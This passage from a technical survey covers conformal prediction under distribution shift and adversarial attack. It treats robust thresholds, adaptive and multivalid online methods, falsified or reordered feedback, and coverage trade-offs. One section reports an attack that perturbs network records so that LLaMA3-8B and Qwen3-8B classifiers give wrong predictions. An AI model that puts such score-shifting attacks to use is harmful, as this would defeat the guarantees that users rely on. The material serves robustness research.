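
or zero if this is negative. To keep it at 1 − α, F(q − ε) has to be at least 1 − α + ρ. The lowest threshold that achieves this is

q = Quant(1 − α + ρ) + ε,

where Quant(u) is the score that a share u of clean scores do not exceed. The value ε moves the threshold itself, while ρ moves the position in the sorted list of scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two adjustments to plan safe movements in changing environments.

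If α = 0.1, ρ = 0.05, ε = 0.10, the ordinary threshold is 0.60, and 75 percent of clean true labels score at most 0.50, then coverage at that threshold can fall to 75 − 5 = 70 percent. To restore 90 percent coverage, the user needs to add ε to the 95 percent quantile of the clean scores. If that quantile is 0.70, the new threshold is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80.

With a finite calibration set, Aolaritei and colleagues take the ⌈n(1−α+ρ)⌉-th smallest score plus ε and prove that

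coverage ≥ ⌈n(1−α+ρ)⌉/(n+1) − ρ.

For n = 99, this is the 95th smallest score, and the bound is 95/100 − 0.05, or 90 percent. Their theorem assumes the test case is independent of the calibration data. But the inequality in step 3 holds at every threshold, so the bound also holds when an attacker chooses the test distribution after seeing q, as long as that distribution is in the ball.

As ρ grows, the guarantee quickly becomes useless. At ρ = 0.09, the threshold in the running example is ε above the highest of the 99 calibration scores. At ρ = 0.10, it is infinite, and every prediction set contains every label. More data would not help, because an attacker who can replace a tenth of the cases can give all of them scores above any finite threshold, which uses up the whole 10 percent error allowance. A user who wants 99 percent coverage reaches this point when the attacker controls 1 percent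 of the cases.

Even below this limit, the guarantee may not protect anyone the attacker targets. Suppose an attacker supplies 5 percent of the traffic, and the user sets ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0. Coverage on ordinary cases is about 95 percent. If none of the attacker's cases are covered, overall coverage is about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, which still meets the 90 percent guarantee.

### From an input budget to a score budget

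The attacker moves inputs, but the formula needs ε, the distance that scores can move. Aolaritei and colleagues connect the two with a Lipschitz condition. A score function is k-Lipschitz if

|S(z) − S(z′)| ≤ k‖z − z′‖

for any two cases z and z′. An input budget of r then gives a score budget of ε = kr. With k = 2 and r = 0.05, no score can move by more than 0.10. The share ρ stays the same, because the replaced cases can have any score anyway.

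This is the same kind of information that the worst-case methods needed for M, and it is just as hard to get for an ordinary network. A continuous score on a compact space of cases, which for ordinary numerical data means a closed and bounded one, does not always satisfy the condition, although Aolaritei and colleagues remark that it does. For example, the square root is continuous from 0 to 1, but it becomes infinitely steep at 0, so no finite k works.

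A user can avoid the problem by choosing ε directly for the scores. The coverage formula remains correct, but the user no longer knows which changes to an input it allows for.

### Tests on altered and natural images

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their threshold on ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a 90 percent coverage target. They added uniform random noise between −u and u to every colour value of the test images and replaced a share p of the test labels with neighbouring labels. The three settings ranged from p = 0.01 and u = 0.25 to p = 0.05 and u = 1. A u of 1 is one standard deviation of the pixel values.

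Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage at each step. The Lévy–Prokhorov threshold kept coverage at or above the target throughout, as did a χ² ball. Their sets were similar in size on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST. The researchers had to tune the χ² radius separately for each setting, while ρ could be set to p.

The choice of ε was less principled. An estimated Lipschitz constant gave a very loose bound, so the researchers used k = 2, which they found was enough to keep coverage valid. This is reasonable for random noise but gives no guarantee against attacks, because an attacker allowed the same change per pixel could change the score by more than the budget of 2u.

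They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs sorted into 182 possible classes. The calibration images came from the same camera positions as the training images, while the test images were taken under shifted conditions, including different positions and dates. Many combinations of ε up to 2 and ρ up to 0.02 brought coverage to 90 percent, and the best of these gave sets of about 7 labels. Finding these combinations required the true labels of the shifted test images, which a user normally does not have at calibration time.

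Long and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet-C, calibrating on 1,000 clean photographs with a 90 percent coverage target. Under artificial Gaussian noise, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell from 87 percent at the mildest severity to 50 percent at the strongest. They chose ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02 so that the Lévy–Prokhorov method reached the target at the mildest severity, but its protection weakened as severity increased.

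Their results also show how average coverage differs from coverage for the user's own calibration set. The table gives the results for the mildest motion blur, across 200 calibration sets.

| Method | Calibration sets that gave at least 90% coverage | Median labels per set, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lévy–Prokhorov, average guarantee | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, with allowance for an unlucky calibration set | 100% | 6.8 |

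The allowance in the second row raises the position in the sorted scores by a further 3.4 percentage points. Long and colleagues also tried a version that adds a fixed amount to the threshold instead. In 34 percent of trials, this pushed the threshold above 1, the maximum possible score, so the sets contained all 1,000 labels.

### Estimating the radius for natural shifts

For ordinary changes in a population, past data give some idea of how large a shift to expect. Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from the hardest parts of the calibration data:

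1. Pick many directions in the space of inputs, at random or by finding the direction in which scores rise most.
2. For each direction, consider regions between two parallel boundaries that contain at least a given share of the inputs, such as a third.
3. Raise the threshold until coverage reaches the target in the worst such region, for nearly all the directions.
4. Find the radius that corresponds to this threshold.

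Cauchois and colleagues tested their robust thresholds on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Standard conformal prediction had 88 percent coverage on the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95 percent, and 80 percent on the new ImageNet images against a target of 90 percent. The robust thresholds raised coverage on both without making the prediction sets much larger. Cauchois and colleagues call their estimate of the radius a heuristic, because future data may not resemble the hard regions of past data.

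Ai and Ren divide a shift into two parts so that users have to guess less. Users can estimate a change in the inputs by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs, then use the estimate to weight the calibration scores. They can't detect a change in how labels depend on inputs without test labels, so they have to assume a radius for it. The insurance applicant who knows of an undisclosed illness is an example of this second kind of change.

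Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, also use unlabelled test inputs. Because total variation distance is impractical to estimate from samples alone, they bound the loss of coverage averaged over all values of α. The true label's score is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of any label for that input. This range is always valid but often wide.

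For a narrower range, they assume that true labels tend to score no worse than labels picked uniformly at random. They found that this assumption usually holds, but they cannot guarantee it. An attack designed to give the true label the worst score would violate the assumption.

### Why an attacker need not respect the estimate

All these estimates use data from before the attack, or from an attack that has already happened. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) states the required assumption explicitly. Its method learns to predict a suitable radius from earlier tasks and uses conformal prediction to add a safety margin. The margin is valid if the new task is exchangeable with the earlier ones. An attacker who waits until the new task to attack violates that condition.

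Testing with simulated attacks has a similar weakness. As Li points out, a drop in coverage gives only a lower bound on how far the scores have shifted. If coverage falls 10 percentage points below the target, the total variation distance δ between the calibration and test scores must be at least 0.10 for that attack. But the test gives no upper bound on δ, even for the same attack, and a stronger attack may shift the scores further.

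Li's experiments on CIC-IDS-2018 show that a weak attack can make δ look too small even when it causes many wrong predictions. In one attack, a separate classifier chose the worst of 20 changes to each network record. This attack turned 66 to 72 percent of the language models' correct predictions into wrong ones, yet coverage under matched calibration stayed close to the 95 percent target. A user might have concluded that δ was near zero. Another attack queried the language model itself to choose among 20 changes, and showed that δ was at least 0.075 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.19 for Qwen3-8B.

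Long and colleagues warn more generally that a radius chosen by trial and error gives a valid guarantee within its ball, but doesn't ensure that the real distribution lies in that ball. For a system under attack, only limits on what the attacker can do can ensure this. For example, if unverified accounts can supply at most 3 percent of the cases, ρ = 0.03 is justified regardless of how those accounts behaved in the past. Even then, the prediction sets may miss the true answer in every case the attacker supplies.

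### The guarantees side by side

The table compares the guarantees when the calibration data are clean. Distributional coverage has two rows because the attacks it covers depend on the choice of distance.

| Guarantee | What chance draws | What the attacker may control | Perturbation attacks covered? | Selection attacks covered? | What the user must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Calibration set and test case | Nothing | No | No | That the data are exchangeable |
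| Worst-case robust | Calibration set and clean test case | The change to each input, within the budget | Yes, up to the budget | No | The budget, and how far it can move the score |
| Probabilistically robust | Calibration set, clean test case and perturbation | Nothing | No, only random noise from the stated distribution | No | The distribution of the noise |
| Distributional, Kullback–Leibler ball around the scores | Calibration set, and test case from the shifted distribution | The distribution of scores, within the radius | Only if the attacked scores stay within the radius | Mild ones; a full selection attack requires an impractical amount of data | The radius |
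| Distributional, Lévy–Prokhorov ball | Calibration set, and test case from the shifted distribution | A limited change to every case, and a share ρ of cases outright | Yes, up to the budget | Only in the overall average, and only if ρ is below α | The budget, how far it can move the score, and ρ |

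## Does updating the threshold after each error stop an adversary?

The guarantee for online conformal prediction, unlike the earlier ones, holds without limits on what the attacker can do. The user makes predictions one at a time, learns after each whether the set contained the true label, and adjusts the threshold. In the long run, the miss rate approaches α on any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses while watching the predictor. This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that conformal coverage offers no protection against adversaries. But the guarantee comes from the feedback rather than from exchangeability, and it covers only the long-run average.

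### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the best-known method, ACI. It replaces the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level α_t that changes after every round. Round t goes as follows.

1. Take the (1 − α_t) quantile of earlier scores as the threshold, and form the prediction set as usual. If α_t is below 0, the set contains every label. If it is above 1, the set is empty.
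2. Find out whether the set contained the true label. Let err_t be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.
3. Update the working level: α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. A lower level means a higher threshold and larger sets, and it takes nine hits to undo the effect of one miss.

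ACI works well for natural changes in the data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices, including those of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage of a version with a fixed level fell far below the 90 percent target during the crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed close to it.

### Proof of the long-run guarantee

1. If α_t is below 0, the set contains every label, so the round is a hit and the level rises. The level can therefore fall only from 0 or above, and by less than γ at a time, so it never drops below −γ. By the same argument, it never rises above 1 + γ.
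2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ Σ(α − err_t).
3. The number of misses is therefore αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ.
4. Since α_{T+1} is between −γ and 1 + γ, the miss rate differs from α by at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

With α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this bound is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T, which is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.81 after 10,000.

The bound is this large because it also covers the case of too few misses, where coverage can be too high. For misses above the target, step 3 gives a much smaller limit of (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21, however long the sequence. After 10,000 rounds the user has had between 819 and 1,021 misses, so coverage is between 89.8 and 91.8 percent.

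### Where the guarantee comes from

The proof uses no probability. It doesn't compare the test score with the ranks of earlier scores, and it would still hold if the scores were random noise.

The proof requires correct feedback after every prediction and prediction sets that can contain every label or none. Suppose a hospital caps its prediction sets at five diagnoses. A set of five can miss the correct diagnosis repeatedly, so the first step of the proof fails, and the working level can keep falling without restoring coverage.

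Averaging coverage over time is also necessary. Srinivas (2025) notes in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that guaranteeing coverage for a single prediction on arbitrary data essentially forces the user to return the whole range of outcomes.

### Useless predictors with perfect coverage

A rule that ignores the input and returns every label in nine rounds out of every ten, and no labels in the tenth, satisfies the long-run guarantee as well as the ordinary one. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call this cheating in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a predictor as a baseline in its experiments.

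Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, explain the problem by distinguishing the gap between average coverage and the target from the average of the gaps in each round. The cheating predictor's average coverage is exactly the 90 percent target, so the first gap is zero. But its coverage is 10 points too high in nine rounds and 90 points too low in the tenth, so the average gap per round is 18 points.

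ACI can behave in a similar way. A common variant moves the threshold q directly, adding η(err_t − α) after each round, where η is the step size. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the data are independent draws from one distribution and η stays constant, this variant's coverage probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 100 percent infinitely often. Shrinking η at a suitable rate makes the coverage probability converge to the target, provided the score distribution also converges, but smaller steps make the method slower to react to a change.

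Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, acknowledge that ACI may reach its target because errors in opposite directions cancel. They propose running several copies with different step sizes and favouring those that did well recently. The new method avoided this problem in their tests. But its bound on coverage over short periods depends on how fast the best working level changes, and an attacker can change that level abruptly.

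### How an attacker can spend the permitted errors

Suppose an attacker can cause a miss whenever the threshold is finite. With the same settings as before, the attacker can make the first 23 predictions miss, because the working level doesn't fall below 0 until after the 23rd miss. Coverage over those rounds is zero, and the long-run bound is too loose to rule this out. ACI then returns every label until the level is back at 0, when the attacker can cause another miss. From then on, ACI behaves like the cheating predictor, with one miss in every ten rounds and every label in the other nine sets.

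Bastani and colleagues produced nearly this result with a sequence of 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5. Each score was higher than any before it, so split conformal prediction would have had zero coverage. ACI reached its target coverage, but mostly by returning the whole range. If the scores are errors in a numerical prediction, ACI's intervals averaged 1.84 in width, out of a possible 2. Intervals just wide enough to cover every outcome would have averaged 0.5.

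An attacker can cause a longer run of misses by submitting easy cases first. Suppose the user compares scores with a fixed reference set, and the attacker starts with 800 cases whose true labels score below the median of that set. ACI covers them all, and its working level rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The attacker can then choose the next 112 cases so that ACI misses every one. The miss rate over all 912 rounds is 12.3 percent, which is still within the bound.

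The attacker can also spread the misses out. If 5 percent of the cases come from an attacker and ACI misses all of them, ACI keeps average coverage near 90 percent by covering about 95 percent of ordinary cases, much as the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold did.

### False, missing and reordered feedback

Someone who reports the outcomes can attack the method without changing the inputs. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when some reports are false. If an attacker makes 500 misses in 10,000 rounds look like hits, the update rule keeps the reported miss rate near 10 percent, so the real rate is about 15 percent. The paper's theorem allows a deviation of up to 5.5 percentage points in this case, plus a term that shrinks over time. If the attacker hides every miss, the threshold keeps falling until every prediction set is empty.

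False reports in the other direction make the sets larger. When Wang and colleagues flipped reports at random in an image classification task, coverage rose above the target and the sets grew. One of their repairs ignores reports that must be false, such as a reported miss when the threshold was so high that the set contained every label. This keeps the threshold from drifting, but the method still has to accept any false report that could be true.

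Missing feedback can have the same effect as false feedback. A bank that hears of a fraud only when a customer complains will record unreported frauds as hits. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method that reduces the amount of feedback the user needs. The user must still learn about every miss, but sees the true label only if the set contains it. The method chooses at random from a fixed list of thresholds, favouring those that have done well, and its miss rate approaches α or less even if the adversary reacts to its earlier choices.

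An attacker may not need to falsify anything if feedback arrives late. In *ConformalShift*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) attacked a simulated heart monitor that used a separate threshold for each type of heartbeat. Their targets were ventricular beats, a type of abnormal beat, that the classifier mistook for normal but whose prediction sets still included the correct label. The attacker could only reorder the events just before the target, moving each by at most four or eight places. Moving a ventricular hit (a beat whose set included the correct label) earlier, or a ventricular miss later, lowers the threshold when the target arrives.

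In one successful attack, reordering lowered the threshold from 0.959 to 0.880. This put it below the target beat's score of 0.906 and removed "ventricular" from the set. The attack worked on 4 of 6 targets with one classifier and 6 of 10 with another, while random reorderings within the same limits worked 4.4 and 12.0 percent of the time. Before the attack, the monitor covered 97 and 92 percent of ventricular beats with these classifiers. The samples are small, and the attacker had full knowledge of the system. This monitor also pulls its thresholds back towards their starting value, so the proof for ACI does not apply to it directly.

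### Multivalid conformal prediction

Bastani and colleagues' own method, multivalid conformal prediction (MVP), has a stronger guarantee that rules out the cheating predictor. The user specifies groups of inputs in advance, which can overlap, and divides the possible thresholds into levels, such as 40 equal ranges. Coverage must approach 90 percent over the rounds in each combination of group and level. The cheating predictor fails this requirement because it has 100 percent coverage at its highest threshold and none at its lowest.

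In each round the user chooses a score function, which the adversary may see. The adversary then chooses the distribution of the input and its label. The user sees the input and picks a threshold as follows.

1. For each group and level, keep a tally of how far past coverage was above or below the target.
2. At each level, combine the tallies of all the groups the new input belongs to.
3. If coverage has been too high at every level, use the lowest threshold. If it has been too low at every level, use the highest.
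4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring levels whose combined tallies have opposite signs. Choose at random between two nearly equal thresholds, one on each side of the boundary between these levels.

In step 4 the true label's score will almost certainly be above both thresholds or below both. A hit brings one level closer to its target and pushes the other further away, and a miss does the reverse. The method sets the probabilities so that these effects balance on average, whatever the adversary does. This works only if the scores don't bunch up in a tiny interval, which the user can ensure by adding a little random noise to them.

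On the sequence of rising scores, MVP's thresholds followed the scores closely, and its intervals averaged 0.53 in width. In another test, Bastani and colleagues added different amounts of noise to share returns on 20 overlapping groups of trading days. MVP's coverage stayed close to its target in every group, while ACI's fell short in most, sometimes by a wide margin.

Conditioning on the threshold is the harder part of the guarantee. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends ACI to groups without this conditioning. The method keeps a number for each group and sets the threshold by adding the numbers for all the groups an input belongs to. In the paper's experiments, its coverage approached the target faster than MVP's.

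Neither method protects an arbitrary set of inputs. The user has to define the groups by something known at prediction time, and "inputs from attackers" is rarely such a group. Within each group, as with separate thresholds for plant species, an attacker can still choose which cases to submit. The guarantee is also weak for combinations that occur rarely. Even with a known distribution, the measured coverage over n rounds would vary by order 1/√n, and MVP's bound multiplies this by a factor that grows with the number of groups and levels.

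MVP's coverage guarantee for each threshold level also requires the adversary to choose a case before MVP draws its threshold. An adversary who sees the threshold first can choose a case that scores just above it, and the guarantee fails.

### The price of guarding against every sequence

Guaranteeing long-run coverage on every sequence can require longer intervals even if nobody attacks. Srinivas compares a method's average interval length with the shortest fixed interval that would have covered enough outcomes in hindsight. A method that stays within a constant factor of that length on every sequence must exceed αT mistakes on some sequences, by a factor that grows with the range of possible scales. Exchangeable data don't force this trade-off. Srinivas also proves that no single method can achieve the best possible trade-off on arbitrary sequences and also be optimal on exchangeable ones.

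*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, November 2026) works out how much stability is lost by enforcing long-run coverage. It asks for a method that meets two requirements.

- On every sequence, and after every number of rounds T, the miss rate is within κT^(−β) of α. The user chooses κ and β, and a larger β makes the requirement stricter.
- If the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution, the coverage probability in each round, given the past data, is as close to 1 − α as possible. The cumulative error is the sum of these gaps over T rounds.

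Split conformal prediction, recalibrated on all past data, has a cumulative error of order √T. Over 10,000 rounds that is an average gap of about one percentage point. Gui and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order for all such distributions, and that the long-run requirement raises the best achievable order to

T^max{1/2, β}.

The requirement therefore doesn't increase the cumulative error's order of growth up to β = 1/2. Above 1/2, the error has to grow faster, even if the user knows the distribution. Gui and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

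The 1/2 comes from ordinary chance. A perfect predictor with a 10 percent chance of a miss in each round would have about 1,000 misses in 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. This variation grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds. If the user allows less variation than that, the method has to cancel out harmless chance variation by deliberately returning sets that are too large or too small.

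The simple method of truncated split conformal prediction achieves the best possible order. It keeps a running tally of misses minus αT. It returns every label if one more miss would put the tally above the permitted range, the empty set if one more hit would put it below, and the ordinary prediction set otherwise.

With β = 1 and κ = 0.5, the tally must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. For α = 0.1, the method then returns every label in at least eight of every ten rounds once it is running, so it is almost the same as the cheating predictor. With a smaller β, the method seldom has to intervene.

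ACI can meet the same long-run requirement if its steps shrink in proportion to T^(−(1−β)). But assuming the scores are spread fairly evenly, its cumulative error then grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than the best possible order for every β between 0 and 1. ACI moves its threshold after every round, while truncation keeps the ordinary threshold until the tally requires a change. The table compares the two for κ = 2.

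| β | Permitted deviation after 10,000 rounds | Growth in cumulative error over 100 times as many rounds, truncated | The same, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.6 points | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 0.3 points | 25 times | 50 times |

Simulations with 500 runs of 250,000 rounds agreed with these rates, and ACI's cumulative error grew faster at all three values of β. Gui and colleagues measured coverage but not set size, and they do not resolve how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts.

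The settings that do the least harm on ordinary data let an attacker cause the most misses. With β = 0.5 and κ = 2, the truncated method permits about 200 misses beyond the expected 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. If the tally is at zero at that point, an attacker who can beat any finite threshold could cause more than 200 misses in a row before the method starts returning every label. A stricter limit would shorten that run, but above β = 0.5 it would also make coverage less stable for users who aren't under attack.
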